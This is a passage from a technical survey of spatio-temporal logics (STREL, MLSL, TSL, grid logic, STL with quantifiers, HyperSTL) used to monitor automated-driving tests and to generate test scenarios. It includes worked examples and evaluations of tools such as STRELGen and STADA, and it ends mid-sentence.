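Spatio-Temporal Reach and Escape Logic (STREL) extends STL with operators that follow connections between vehicles. *Monitoring Mobile and Spatially Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes STREL as a generalisation of an earlier logic whose locations could not move. Nenzi, Bartocci and colleagues revised the definition in *A Logic for Monitoring Dynamic Networks of Spatially-distributed Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) and applied the logic to a wireless sensor network and a simulated COVID-19 epidemic.

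Each vehicle in traffic is a node in a graph, with its own signals, such as speed. An arrow from one vehicle to another might mean that the other vehicle is the next one ahead, or that it is visible. Each arrow has a length, for example in metres, and the arrows can change over time.

A STREL formula is true or false for one vehicle at one time. Temporal operators refer to other times for the same vehicle, and spatial operators refer to other vehicles at the same time.

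| Operator | True at a vehicle when |
|---|---|
| $\varphi\,\mathcal{R}_{[a,b]}\,\psi$ (reach) | a route with a length from $a$ to $b$ leads to a vehicle where $\psi$ is true, and $\varphi$ is true at every earlier vehicle on the route, including the first |
| $\mathcal{E}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$ (escape) | a route passes only through vehicles where $\varphi$ is true, and the shortest distance from its first vehicle to its last is from $a$ to $b$ |
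| somewhere within $d$, $\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is true at some vehicle within distance $d$ |
| everywhere within $d$, $\varphi$ | $\varphi$ is true at every vehicle within distance $d$ |
| $\varphi$ surrounded by $\psi$, within $d$ | $\varphi$ is true here, and no route through $\varphi$-vehicles leads either to a vehicle within $d$ where both $\varphi$ and $\psi$ are false, or to a $\varphi$-vehicle at distance $d$ or more |

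Spatial "reach" follows arrows between vehicles at a single instant, whereas a drive reaches a bad state over time. If $\varphi$ and $\psi$ refer only to the present, $\varphi\,\mathcal{R}\,\psi$ describes a set of joint states, so "eventually $\varphi\,\mathcal{R}\,\psi$" is single-region reachability, however many vehicles the route contains.

STREL can require the same car to merge and then brake without using a variable. In "eventually, somewhere, (merge and, within 2 seconds, brake)", the car that merges must also be the one that brakes within 2 seconds. But STREL has no variables for naming vehicles, so once a spatial operator shifts evaluation from the ego vehicle to another car, the formula can refer back to the ego vehicle only if that vehicle has its own label.

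### A queue among five vehicles

Suppose the ego vehicle approaches a point where the road splits and then joins again. A tester wants to know whether a chain of slow vehicles leads from the ego vehicle to a stopped one within 60 m. Let "slow" mean at most 10 m/s and "stopped" at most 0.5 m/s:

$$(v \leq 10)\;\mathcal{R}_{[0,60]}\;(v \leq 0.5)$$

The ego vehicle travels at 8 m/s. On the left branch, B travels at 6 m/s and C is stationary. On the right branch, D travels at 14 m/s. K is stationary where the branches meet. The arrows run from the ego vehicle to B (20 m), B to C (25 m), C to K (30 m), the ego vehicle to D (30 m) and D to K (20 m).

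| Route | Length (m) | Lowest "slow" margin before the last vehicle | "Stopped" margin of the last vehicle | Smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ego | 0 | none needed | −7.5 | −7.5 |
| ego, B | 20 | 2 | −5.5 | −5.5 |
| ego, B, C | 45 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| ego, D | 30 | 2 | −13.5 | −13.5 |
| ego, D, K | 50 | −4 | 0.5 | −4 |
| ego, B, C, K | 75 | too long | too long | does not count |

The robustness is the largest number in the last column, 0.5, so the formula is true.

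The same graph shows how "reach" differs from "escape". With an interval of 60 to 100 m, "reach" is true because the route through B and C to K is 75 m long. "Escape" through slow vehicles is false for that interval, because K is only 50 m away by the shortest route.

The score of 0.5 is in metres per second, and distance only determines which routes count. Moving C doesn't change the score until the route to it exceeds the 60 m limit. If C were 16 m further ahead, the route would be 61 m long and would no longer count, so the score would drop from 0.5 to −4. STREL robustness therefore lacks a guarantee that STL robustness can give, because a tiny error in position can reverse the verdict even when the score is well above zero.

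### Length and expressive power

A program could write the queue formula in plain STL by listing every route that visits no vehicle twice. If any vehicle can follow any other, there are 65 such routes from the ego vehicle in a group of five and 986,410 in a group of ten. Bonin and colleagues' warning about formula length is therefore justified for chains, where the growth is even faster than exponential.

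STL can still state the condition for any fixed list of vehicles, so the problem here is only the formula's length. As with the loop of waiting cars, the formula can be shorter if a program does the search outside it. Here the program computes the length of the shortest chain of slow vehicles that ends at a stopped one, and the formula only requires this length to be at most 60 m. In the example the length is 45 m, so the margin is 15 m, a more useful number than 0.5 m/s. However, readers must look at the program to find out what the predicate means, while STREL defines its operators once for all formulas.

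Bonin and colleagues report no test of STREL with people reading or writing formulas, so it remains an open question whether people make fewer mistakes with it. Its operators can also be misread. "Somewhere" includes the starting vehicle, so "there is a car somewhere within 10 m" is true at every car, even one alone on the road. "Surrounded" doesn't require any other vehicle to be nearby. Under the definition in the table, a fast car alone on the road is "surrounded by slow cars" because no route leads out through other vehicles.

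### Colours for types of road user

Predicates such as "is a pedestrian" are only true or false, so they give no margin. Bonin and colleagues give the example of a motorbike approaching a pedestrian hidden behind a car. STREL can express that a motorbike has a pedestrian ahead within a safe distance, but its score can't measure how close the scene is to meeting that condition.

Colored STREL extends STREL by attaching a set of types, or "colours", to each predicate. For example, the predicate "fast" with the colours car and bus equals speed minus a threshold for a car or bus, and minus infinity for anything else. The "reach" operator then considers only routes through road users of the permitted types, which also reduces the computation.

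The score now comes from a number, but often not the most important one. If a moving motorbike reaches a pedestrian walking at 1.4 m/s, the score can't exceed 1.4, whether the motorbike travels at 5 or 20 m/s. Distance still acts only as a cut-off in Bonin and colleagues' definition, although they write that the score also reflects how close the two paths come. A gradient-based search would need a smoother version of the definition to bring the motorbike and pedestrian closer together.

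### Generating dangerous scenes with STRELGen

STRELGen, the program that Bonin and colleagues built around this logic, uses a diffusion model to generate traffic. From a map and 5 seconds of recorded movement, the model turns random noise $z$ into a scene $M(z)$, which contains the paths of all road users for the next 6 seconds. The same noise always gives the same scene, so the program can calculate how a small change in $z$ would change the formula's score $\rho$. It adjusts $z$ step by step to increase

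$$J(z) = \rho(M(z)) - \lambda \cdot \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z \rVert^2$$

The last term penalises unlikely noise to keep the traffic realistic, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Each road user has its own score, and for dangerous behaviour the program uses a smoothed maximum of these scores, because only one road user needs to be dangerous. If the formula is still false after a fixed number of steps, the program starts again with new noise. The diffusion model needs no retraining. For simple scenes, a GPU implementation cut the time per step from about 8 seconds to 0.15 seconds.

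The model was trained on Argoverse 2, a collection of more than 250,000 driving scenes from six regions of the United States. For the evaluation, Bonin and colleagues chose three scenes with many road users or many types of road user, and applied one formula to each. The baseline was the same diffusion model without guidance. The table gives the number of generated scenes, out of 30, in which a vehicle came within 0.9 m of another road user.

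| Formula | Without guidance | STRELGen |
|---|---|---|
| A fast vehicle is near a moving pedestrian or cyclist | 0 | 5 |
| A fast vehicle has a slow one close ahead | 5 | 19 |
| A fast car is surrounded by slow cars | 0 | 7 |

Guidance also raised the share of scenes that satisfied their formula from about 13.6% to 100%. The 100% figure is less impressive than it looks because the program restarts until it succeeds. Without guidance, it would take about seven attempts on average to draw a scene that satisfies the formula. Bonin and colleagues do not report whether this would take more computation than guidance. The 13.6% is also an average across formulas, so there could be a formula that unguided scenes almost never satisfy.

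The near-collisions are better evidence, since none of the formulas requires an approach to within 0.9 m. But the other distances in the study are measured between the centres of road users. If the 0.9 m is also measured this way, two cars 1.8 m wide can overlap side by side without being counted. The evidence that the scenes remain realistic comes mainly from looking at examples. The study also did not test a driving system, because the diffusion model generates every path.

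The experiment also provides little support for the argument about long formulas. All three formulas require a condition to hold at some instant, so they are examples of single-region reachability, with no order of events or deadline. The first two concern pairs of road users, which STL with quantifiers can describe just as briefly. A fast car on an empty road would satisfy the third.

### Multi-Lane Spatial Logic

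Other logics describe traffic by lanes instead of a graph. Multi-Lane Spatial Logic (MLSL) dates from 2011 and was designed to prove that motorway manoeuvres are safe. A car reserves the stretch of lane it occupies plus its braking distance. To change lanes, it can first "claim" the new lane, which represents using the turn signal, and then reserve both lanes during the change. Formulas divide the visible road into adjacent pieces. For example, $re(\text{ego}) \frown \text{free}$ describes a stretch reserved by the ego vehicle followed by free road. Formulas written one above another describe neighbouring lanes.

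Linker and Hilscher (2015), in *Proof Theory of a Multi-Lane Spatial Logic*, extend MLSL with lengths and prove that its spatial part is undecidable, meaning that no program can determine for every formula whether some traffic situation satisfies it. Their proof uses cars to represent the steps of a simple computer with two counters. Each step takes up a stretch of road, the lane represents the computer's state, and the number of reservations represents the value of each counter. Some traffic situation satisfies the resulting formula exactly when the computer eventually halts, which no program can decide in general. The proof needs an unlimited number of cars.

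This result limits tools that look for contradictions between rules or try to construct a situation from an arbitrary formula, but it doesn't prevent monitoring. *Monitoring of Traffic Manoeuvres with Imprecise Information* (Ody, 2017) gives a procedure that decides whether an MLSL formula holds throughout one recorded drive. *Specification and Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2021) finds the same difference in a logic based on road maps. No algorithm can decide, for every formula, whether some situation satisfies it, but checking a given finite situation only requires trying the objects and positions in it.

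Ody could not define a useful margin for MLSL because the logic's basic statements contain no quantities. Instead, the procedure can check whether a formula would still hold if positions were wrong by up to a distance $\delta$ and the timing of lane-change actions by up to $\varepsilon$. A tester could obtain a margin in metres by repeating the check with different values of $\delta$.

### Scenarios without distances

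The traffic scenario logic (TSL) of Wang and colleagues represents only the lanes vehicles are in, their relative positions (ahead, behind or level) and the order in which these change. It leaves out distances and durations, so two drives with the same order of changes count as the same scenario. This keeps the number of scenarios manageable.

Given a road map, a starting situation and a number of steps, the logic solver Telingo lists every scenario the rules allow. One rule, for example, prevents a car from passing from behind another car to ahead of it without first being level with it. For overtaking on a two-lane motorway, the solver finds four shortest scenarios. In one, the car behind changes lanes and overtakes. In two others, both cars start to change lanes and one of them gives up. In the last, the car in front moves over to make way. Wang and colleagues show how to translate such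 scenarios into a standard format for simulators, but TSL doesn't cover pedestrians.

*Hybrid Spatiotemporal Logic for Automotive Applications* (Tulcan, Bohrer et al., 2026) divides the road into a grid. The operators Front, Back, Left and Right move the point of view by one cell, $@_v$ moves it to vehicle $v$, and another operator names the current cell. Temporal operators keep the point of view at the same cell, whereas in STREL they follow a vehicle. "At B, eventually a hazard" therefore refers to the cell B occupies now, while "eventually, at B, a hazard" refers to the cell B occupies at that later time.

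Their model-checker generates all the traces that satisfy a formula, so it can produce test cases. On a grid of 5 by 3 cells, two vehicles have about 2.6 billion possible four-step traces. If each vehicle can only stay in place or move one cell forward, at most 14,400 remain. An algorithm that uses such limits on motion performed particularly well on long drives and platoons, where the simplest algorithm reached the 10-minute time limit on larger cases. It brought no benefit in a scenario with a road hazard, because the formula left the hazard's position open in most cells.

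Traffic Sequence Charts are a visual notation that shows a scenario as a chronological series of pictures of where the vehicles must be. Bozga and Sifakis mention a visual formal language of this kind, inspired by diagrams of messages between programs. Pictures make it easier for engineers to check whether a scenario is what they intended, but a monitor still needs a precise meaning for each picture.

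### Boxed in for three seconds

Suppose the ego vehicle is in the middle lane of three. It is boxed in if there is a vehicle at most 10 m ahead in its lane, and a vehicle on each side that overlaps it lengthwise. In STL with quantifiers, "the ego vehicle is boxed in for 3 seconds" is:

$$F\,G_{[0,3]}\bigl(\exists i\,\text{ahead}_i \wedge \exists j\,\text{left}_j \wedge \exists k\,\text{right}_k\bigr)$$

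With nine other vehicles, this expands to 27 conditions in plain STL. Each condition involves only one other vehicle, so the expansion doesn't have to list all 504 ordered groups of three.

In STREL, the formula at the ego vehicle is:

$$F\,G_{[0,3]}\bigl(\top\,\mathcal{R}^{\text{front}}_{(0,10]}\,\top \;\wedge\; \top\,\mathcal{R}^{\text{left}}_{(0,5]}\,\top \;\wedge\; \top\,\mathcal{R}^{\text{right}}_{(0,5]}\,\top\bigr)$$

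"Front" measures the gap to a vehicle ahead in the same lane. "Left" and "right" measure the sideways distance to a vehicle that overlaps the ego vehicle lengthwise on that side. The intervals exclude zero so that the ego vehicle doesn't count as its own neighbour. The operator "surrounded" would be wrong here because it doesn't distinguish between the sides.

The grid logic has no seconds, so the formula has to count samples. With one sample per second and $X$ for "at the next sample", it is:

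$$F(\beta \wedge X\beta \wedge XX\beta \wedge XXX\beta), \quad \beta = @_{\text{ego}}(\text{Front car} \wedge \text{Left car} \wedge \text{Right car})$$

With a sample every 0.1 seconds, the formula would need 31 copies of $\beta$.

All three versions are short, but their margins differ greatly. Suppose that for 3 seconds B is 8 m ahead, C overlaps the ego vehicle by 3 m on the left and D overlaps it by 1 m on the right, with every car in the centre of a 3.5 m lane. The STL margin is 1 m, from D. If D were 1.5 m further back, the margin would be −0.5 m, which a search could use as a sign that the drive was close to the target. The STREL score would jump from plus infinity to minus infinity, because the formula contains only positions. The grid formula is either true or false, and its value might not change if D stayed in the same cell.

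The tools for STREL and MLSL also differ. MoonLight, by Nenzi and colleagues, monitors STREL formulas. In *Monitoring Spatially Distributed Cyber-Physical Systems with Alternating Finite Automata*, Balakrishnan and Paul (2025) translate these formulas into automata that can also monitor a system while it runs, and demonstrate this on a simulated drone swarm. For MLSL, *Introducing Liveness into Multi-lane Spatial Logic lane change controllers using UPPAAL* (2018) uses an existing model-checker, UPPAAL, to examine lane-change controllers.

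| Logic | Time | Margin | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL with quantifiers | seconds | in the units of the predicates, including metres | Breach and S-TaLiRo, after expansion for a fixed list of vehicles |
| STREL and Colored STREL | seconds | from signals such as speed, with distance only as a cut-off | MoonLight, the automata of Balakrishnan and Paul, the PyTorch library of Bonin and colleagues |
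| MLSL | every instant of a recording, in the procedure of Ody | none, but the procedure can test a chosen error | UPPAAL for controllers |
| TSL | order only | none | Telingo |
| Grid logic | counted steps | none | the model-checker of Tulcan and colleagues |

STL with quantifiers is the best choice for searching for drives in which the ego vehicle is boxed in, because its score changes as the other vehicles move closer. STREL is more useful for monitoring queues and other chains of unknown length, where a true-or-false verdict may be enough.

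## Specifying the traffic situation a test must contain

A rule about overtaking tests the ego vehicle only in drives where it overtakes, and random traffic may never produce such a drive. In the *STADA* experiments, two driving systems drove through a simulated town among randomly placed vehicles. Neither overtook a bicycle, even with ten times as many vehicles. A monitor for "keep a safe distance while overtaking a bicycle" would have passed all these drives vacuously. A tester therefore needs a second formula that describes the situation, and a way to produce drives that satisfy it.

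### A dangerous cut-in, clause by clause

ISO 34502 is an international standard for evaluating automated driving with critical scenarios. For motorway traffic, it combines three kinds of road (main carriageway, merge zone and exit zone), two manoeuvres by the ego vehicle (keeping or changing lane) and four by another vehicle (cutting in, cutting out, approaching too fast from behind and driving too slowly ahead). This gives 24 scenarios. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (Reimann, Bray and colleagues, 2024) formalises them in STL.

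All the formulas share one template, in which the drive starts safely on the right kind of road and a disturbance then leads to danger. Let $V$ mean that the lengthwise and sideways distances between the ego vehicle and car B are both shorter than the RSS safe distances. Danger is a violation that lasts at least $m$ seconds, so $D = G_{[0,m]}\,V$. If $L$ is the lane in which the ego vehicle starts, the formula for a cut-in while the ego vehicle keeps its lane is:

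$$G_{[0,0.6]}\neg V \wedge \text{main road} \wedge (\text{ego in } L\;U\;D) \wedge \neg\text{B in } L \wedge F\bigl(D \wedge F_{[0,m]}(\text{both in } L \wedge \text{B ahead})\bigr)$$

| Clause | Requirement | Drives it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| $G_{[0,0.6]}\neg V$ | The first 0.6 seconds are safe. | The cars are too close from the start. |
| main road | Both cars start on the main carriageway. | The encounter belongs to a merge or exit zone. |
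| ego in $L\;U\;D$ | The ego vehicle keeps its lane until danger arises. | The ego vehicle changes lane first. |
| $\neg$B in $L$ | B starts outside the ego lane. | B was already in the lane. |
| $F(D \wedge \dots)$ | Danger arises, and within $m$ seconds B is in the ego lane and ahead. | B cuts in at a safe distance, or stays in its own lane. |

Early versions lacked the first clause. Without it, "the ego vehicle keeps its lane until danger arises" is true immediately in any drive that begins with danger, whatever the ego vehicle does. Most of the formulas were trivially true for such drives.

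The earlier drive in which B cuts in and brakes satisfies this formula. Suppose both cars are 1.8 m wide and travel at 20 m/s. With Reimann and colleagues' parameters, the safe lengthwise distance is 32 m, so the 18 m gap is too short from the start. The drive still starts safely because the cars are 1.7 m apart sideways at second 0, and they need only 1.1 m if neither is moving sideways. At second 2 the sideways distance is down to 0.6 m and B's nearer side has crossed the lane line, so the danger and the cut-in occur at the same time.

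Defining danger by RSS avoids the need to choose a fixed gap. If B cut in 40 m ahead at the same speed, the drive would not qualify, but it would if the ego vehicle were travelling at 30 m/s, because the safe distance would then be about 85 m.

If the ego vehicle notices B early and slows down, it may prevent the danger, and the drive then doesn't match the scenario's definition. A tester who keeps only matching drives would discard some of the ego vehicle's best responses.

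### How well the formulas match recorded traffic

Reimann and colleagues checked seven of the 24 formulas on highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways. The recordings contain no merge or exit zones, and the program could not handle the one scenario with three cars.

Of 99,656 pairs of cars that came dangerously close at some point, 32,398 had first kept a safe distance for at least 0.6 seconds. These 32,398 encounters served as the reference set, and the formulas matched 74.2% of them. The standard treats "acceleration" and "deceleration" as differences in speed between the two cars. Also counting cars that were actually speeding up or slowing down raised the share to 93.5%. Allowing the cars to overlap lengthwise, and counting cars that cut in behind the ego vehicle, raised it to 96.1%. Requiring the danger to last 0.6 seconds made little difference (96.8%).

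The reported precision of 100% follows from the definitions. The study counts any encounter that goes from safe to dangerous as a "disturbance", and every formula requires that change, so false alarms are impossible. The recordings also have no labels for the type of disturbance. The check therefore shows that the scenarios cover nearly all encounters that become dangerous under RSS, but not whether a driver would have considered those encounters critical.

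An encounter can also match more than one formula. The seven formulas produced 52,594 matches for 24,038 encounters, an average of more than two per encounter. For example, a slightly slower car that cuts in can also match the scenario for a slow car ahead.

Other definitions give very different counts of cut-ins in the same recordings. Reimann and colleagues cite a study that counted 144 when it defined danger as less than 4 seconds to collision, and 7,219 when it defined danger as a following gap of less than 2 seconds. They call the second figure similar to their own 9,364, but theirs includes cars that cut in behind the ego vehicle, which the other study did not count. Their original formula, which requires the other car to be in front, gives 4,091.

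### Generating a drive from a formula

Recordings of real drives can show that a formula misses cases, but they rarely contain the strange drives that show a formula is too loose. A program that generates drives from the formula can produce them. In one generated drive, Reimann and colleagues found two cars that counted as a danger to each other although they were far apart, so they tightened the definition. They compared an old version with a new one by generating drives that satisfied one but not the other.

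Existing tools were too slow for this kind of interactive work. *Optimization-Based Model Checking and Trace Synthesis for Complex STL Specifications (Extended Version)* (Sato, An and colleagues, 2024) presents a faster method based on mixed-integer linear programming, in which a solver looks for numbers and yes-or-no values that together satisfy a list of linear constraints.

The solver divides the drive into $N$ intervals and chooses when each one ends, along with the cars' positions and speeds at those times. It also marks every part of the formula as true or false in every interval. Some constraints link these truth values to the motion. If "the gap is at most 10 m" is marked true in an interval, the gap must be at most 10 m throughout it. Other constraints encode the logic, such as the rule that "eventually $\psi$" is true in one interval if $\psi$ is true there or "eventually $\psi$"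 is true in the next. The whole formula must be true in the first interval.

Letting the solver choose the times keeps the problem small. Three intervals were enough for the ISO cut-in, while fixed steps of 0.1 seconds would need 100 values for each part of the formula in a 10-second drive.

The table gives the time in seconds that each tool needed to generate a drive for the ISO scenarios. ForeSee, like Breach, is a falsification tool.

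| Ego vehicle | Other car | Sato and colleagues | Breach | ForeSee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| keeps lane | cuts in | 0.4 | 8.9 | over 600 |
| keeps lane | is behind and faster | 0.2 | over 600 | over 600 |
| keeps lane | is ahead and slower | 0.4 | over 600 | over 600 |
| changes lane | cuts in | 9.9 | 31.2 | 435.8 |
| changes lane | cuts out | 2.4 | over 600 | 58.9 |
| changes lane | is behind and faster | 0.6 | 33.6 | 187.2 |
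| changes lane | is ahead and slower | 1.5 | 38.8 | over 600 |

The comparison favours the new method because the cars follow very simple equations of motion. The solver needs equations it can turn into linear constraints, whereas Breach and ForeSee can work with a complete driving system whose equations are unknown. But the solver can prove that a formula has no solution with at most $N$ intervals and a margin of at least 0.1, which would reveal a contradiction between two rules.

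A formula for generating drives needs conditions that a formula for monitoring recorded drives can omit. When the team first generated drives in which one car comes too close to another, some had a car jump past the one ahead or travel far above the speed limit. The team had to add conditions that the gap can't become negative and that speeds stay between 2 and 27 m/s. A monitor doesn't need the gap condition because recorded cars already satisfy it.

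### Traffic as a sequence of scenes

Klischat and Althoff, in *Synthesizing Traffic Scenarios from Formal Specifications for Testing Automated Vehicles*, use a simpler kind of specification, a fixed sequence of scenes. Each scene is a set of predicates about which lane a vehicle is in, who is behind whom, and whether a vehicle is before, inside or past the area where two routes cross. A lane change by car 0 might have three scenes:

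1. Car 0 is behind car 1 in the right lane, and car 2 is in the left lane.
2. Car 0 may be in either lane, but it is behind car 1 and ahead of car 2.
3. Car 0 is in the left lane, ahead of car 2.

If $P_0$, $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the three sets of predicates and each of the first two scenes lasts between $a$ and $b$ seconds, the sequence corresponds to the STL formula $P_0\,U_{[a,b]}\,(P_1\,U_{[a,b]}\,G\,P_2)$.

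A mixed-integer solver chooses when each scene begins and how the vehicles move. It must apply a scene's predicates only while that scene lasts. For "car 0 is at least $r$ metres behind car 1", the constraint on their positions $s_0$ and $s_1$ is

$$s_1 - s_0 > r - M(1 - \alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is 1 during the scene and 0 otherwise, and $M$ is a very large number. During the scene, the last term disappears and the distance must exceed $r$. At other times the right-hand side is so far below zero that any realistic positions satisfy the constraint.

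Klischat and Althoff generated 120 specifications for four vehicles on a motorway where lanes merge. The solver produced drives for 71 of them, in 0.21 seconds on average. Most of the others required overtaking manoeuvres that the vehicles couldn't finish in the 8.5 seconds available. For six vehicles at a T-junction, the solver produced drives for all 557 specifications, in 2.29 seconds on average.

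To turn a generated drive into a test, a tester replaces the planned ego vehicle with one controlled by the driving software. The solver planned the ego vehicle's motion together with that of the other vehicles, as the diffusion model in STRELGen does. If the software brakes where the solver had the ego vehicle accelerate, the other vehicles still follow their planned paths, and "car 0 is ahead of the ego vehicle" may never become true. Klischat and Althoff suggest making the other vehicles react to the ego vehicle as a next step. Until then, a tester has to check the formula again after the test.

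In *Synthesizing Traffic Scenarios from Formal Specifications Using Reachability Analysis*, Finkeldei and Althoff (2023) made the method much faster. Their program first computes the states each vehicle can reach at each time step without violating the specification. When two vehicles could violate an order between them, it divides the disputed range using a simple rule. It then works backwards and removes states from which a vehicle couldn't complete its part. Finally, it plans each vehicle's path separately within the remaining states.

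At a T-junction with six vehicles, this took 11.7 milliseconds instead of 3.09 seconds. Across the junction tests, the method was between 39 and 264 times as fast. But the vehicles drove less smoothly. In the six-vehicle case, the sum of squared accelerations was 503 instead of 138. The method can also miss a solution that exists, because it divides the states according to a fixed rule.

The implementation supports only "and" and "always", with predicates attached to particular time steps. It therefore can't handle the ISO cut-in, which needs "eventually". *Scenario Factory 2.0*, by Finkeldei, Thees and colleagues, includes generation from formal specifications and falsification in an open-source toolbox.

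### From a traffic rule to test drives

*STADA* starts from a traffic rule and puts real driving software in control of the ego vehicle. The rules are written in SceneFlow, a language that represents each instant as a scene graph. The nodes are vehicles, lanes and junctions, and the arrows are relations such as "ahead of" and "near". An atomic predicate is a condition on a set of nodes. For example, "the ego vehicle is behind a bicycle" means that the set of bicycles ahead of it is not empty. The temporal operators measure time in steps rather than seconds. According to *STADA*, SceneFlow can express 110 of the 114 rules in Virginia's traffic regulations that apply to an automated driving system.

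The rule for overtaking a bicycle is

$$\bigl(\text{behind} \wedge \text{safe distance} \wedge F\,\text{in front}\bigr) \rightarrow X\bigl(\text{safe distance}\;U\;\text{in front}\bigr)$$

where "behind" and "in front" give the ego vehicle's position relative to the bicycle. The program turns such a rule into test drives in five steps.

1. **Split the rule.** The "if" half is the precondition and the "then" half is the postcondition. Only the precondition guides the generation of drives.
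2. **List the ways to satisfy the precondition.** "$p$ or $q$" becomes three separate cases: only $p$, only $q$, or both. One rule about following another car begins with "not (too close and in the same lane and behind)". Seven combinations of the three conditions make this true, and four of them are physically possible.
3. **Draw a relational graph for each way.** The nodes are the road users and parts of the road, and each arrow has a relation and a time, such as "initially", "next" or "eventually". In the bicycle graph, the bicycle is ahead of the ego vehicle initially and behind it eventually. The tester limits the number of nodes of each type. The program discards contradictory graphs and duplicates.
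4. **Place the vehicles and plan their routes.** The starting positions must match the "initially" arrows, and the program looks for destinations that fit the later ones. It then finds several short routes and selects ones that differ as much as possible.
5. **Simulate and check.** The driving software receives only a route. The program steers the other vehicles along theirs, speeding them up when they are behind the ego vehicle and slowing them down when they are ahead, so that they stay close. It then checks whether the precondition came true.

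The experiment used eight rules, a relaxed version of one of them, and two driving systems, TransFuser++ and InterFuser. Each system drove 80 times, with two placements and two routes for each of 20 graphs. The finest coverage criterion counts how many of the 15 feasible graphs occurred in at least one drive, and the coarsest counts how many of the nine preconditions were true in at least one drive.

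| Method | Graphs covered (of 15) | Preconditions covered (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
| *STADA* | 12 | 7 |
| Random placement, ten times as many vehicles | 5 | 4 |
| Random placement, same number of vehicles | 2 or 3 | 2 |
| ScenicNL, a language model that writes scenario programs | 1 or 2 | 1 or 2 |

The table gives two numbers where the two driving systems had different results. On the finest criterion, the new method covered more than twice as much as the best alternative. It passed that alternative's final coverage after 10 to 12 drives.

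ScenicNL's result is weak evidence of what language models can do now, because ScenicNL used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and had one attempt per rule. Only three of its eight programs compiled, so 44 of its 80 drives counted as empty.

Every method failed to cover the same two rules. One applies when two cars approaching a junction are both at it in the next step, 0.05 seconds later. The relaxed version replaced "next" with "eventually", and both systems then covered it. But this version also accepts a drive in which one car reaches the junction long before the other, when a different right-of-way rule may apply. STL can easily express a half-second deadline, which would have stayed closer to the original meaning.

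The other uncovered rule concerns overtaking in the opposing lane. The program planned such routes, but neither driving system followed them, because neither had learned to overtake this way.

A possible remedy is to block every other route to the goal, as the organisers of the DARPA parking test did. Badithela and Murray's algorithm blocks moves between grid cells until every remaining route visits the tester's chosen places in order, while keeping as many separate routes open as possible. For some layouts, no set of fixed obstacles works, so the environment would have to react to the vehicle. A driving system that simply stops in front of the obstacles would also leave the rule untested.

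### Programs that produce traffic

Testers can also write a program or script that generates the traffic, instead of a formula that the traffic must satisfy. Scenic is a programming language in which the tester gives ranges or probabilities for positions and behaviour, and each run samples specific values from them. OpenSCENARIO is an industry standard for scripts that list the vehicles' actions and the events that trigger them.

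Suppose a script places B 18 m ahead in the next lane and makes it move over once it is 40 m ahead. At 20 m/s, the simulator can follow this script exactly without producing a dangerous cut-in as defined above. Conversely, a cut-in by an unscripted car would satisfy a formula that begins "there exists a car".

One advantage of a program over a formula is that it can run without a solver. A Scenic program also determines how often each version of the scenario occurs, whereas a formula does not indicate which of the drives that satisfy it are common on real roads.

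The two work well together, and *STADA* combines them by translating the "initially" arrows of each graph into a Scenic program, in which "near" becomes a required distance of 10 to 16 m. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, combined formal descriptions of scenarios with formal safety properties and repeated selected simulations on a test track. Edviken and Lundström (2021), in *Safety assurance of autonomous vehicles using temporal logic in scenario-based simulations*, report that 93.3% of the cases that were safe in those simulations were also safe on the track.

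Edviken and Lundström used a similar set-up to test the trajectory planner of Zenseact, a Swedish developer of driving software. Scenic programs described a car ahead and a cut-in, and metric temporal logic formulas required a safe distance and no unnecessary hard braking. Another formula for the cut-in would identify runs in which the Scenic program worked as written but did not produce a dangerous cut-in.

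### Coverage and safety

If a set of drives covers a precondition, the monitor could check the rule at least once, but the ego vehicle may still have broken it. *STADA* reports how often preconditions came true, but not how often the driving systems then violated the postconditions. A system that passed every bicycle at a distance of 20 cm could have the same coverage as one that passed at 2 m.

Coverage also ignores differences within a graph. Following a car at 5 m/s and at 25 m/s can count as the same case, so one drive is enough to cover both. Every case counts equally, however rarely drivers meet it. All the drives took place in one simulated town, in clear weather at noon.

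The percentage also depends on how the rules are worded. Replacing the three conditions in the car-following rule with a single predicate, "following too closely", would reduce the seven combinations to one. That rule and a similar one about emergency vehicles contribute eight of the 15 graphs. Without them, *STADA* would cover five of the remaining seven graphs and the best alternative two, so its lead doesn't depend on how those two rules are worded.

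Missing coverage is easier to interpret, because a rule whose precondition never came true remains untested. The tester still needs to know why it never came true. If two cars did not arrive at a junction together, the tester can adjust the timing and try again, but better timing will not produce overtaking in the opposing lane until the driving software can attempt it.

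## Attack, response and whether a failure was avoidable

A drive can be an unfair test even if it contains the situation the tester wanted. If car B swerves in 2 m ahead of the ego vehicle and brakes to a standstill, no driving software could prevent the collision, so the developer learns nothing from the failure. A collision is avoidable if the ego vehicle could have prevented it with a feasible response after the danger became observable.

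The recorded trace alone doesn't determine whether a failure was avoidable. Suppose the ego vehicle brakes at 3 m/s² and hits B. On a dry road it could have braked at 8 m/s² and stopped in time, but on packed snow 3 m/s² might be all the tyres allow. The positions, speeds and accelerations are the same in both drives, so any STL formula over them gives the same verdict. Recording the friction as well would distinguish the two drives, but someone would still have to work out whether harder braking would have prevented the collision.

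In simple cases, a predicate can contain that calculation. The school-bus rule exempted a car without enough room to stop, so it already referred to a drive that did not happen. The rule needed only a stopping distance because the bus was stationary. When the other vehicle is also moving, the tester has to compare whole drives.

| Kind of claim | Driving sentence | What a tester needs to check it |
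|---|---|---|
| Property of one trace | The ego vehicle touched B. | the recorded drive |
| Comparison of traces | With B moving exactly as it did, another response would have prevented the contact. | the recorded drive and a feasible alternative |
| Strategy | From here, the ego vehicle can avoid contact whatever B does. | a way to respond to every move B could make |

### Comparing a drive with its alternatives

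*Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) uses route planning to illustrate the difference. A single trace is enough to judge whether a vehicle reached its goal, but judging whether it took the shortest route requires comparing it with the other routes. Properties that relate several traces are called hyperproperties. *Hyperproperties of real-valued signals* (Nguyen, Kapinski and colleagues, 2017) introduced HyperSTL to express them for such signals.

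HyperSTL adds quantifiers over traces, and its predicates can read several traces at the same instant. Let $\pi$ and $\pi'$ be two drives and $t_r$ the time from which the ego vehicle may respond. "Every collision was avoidable" then becomes:

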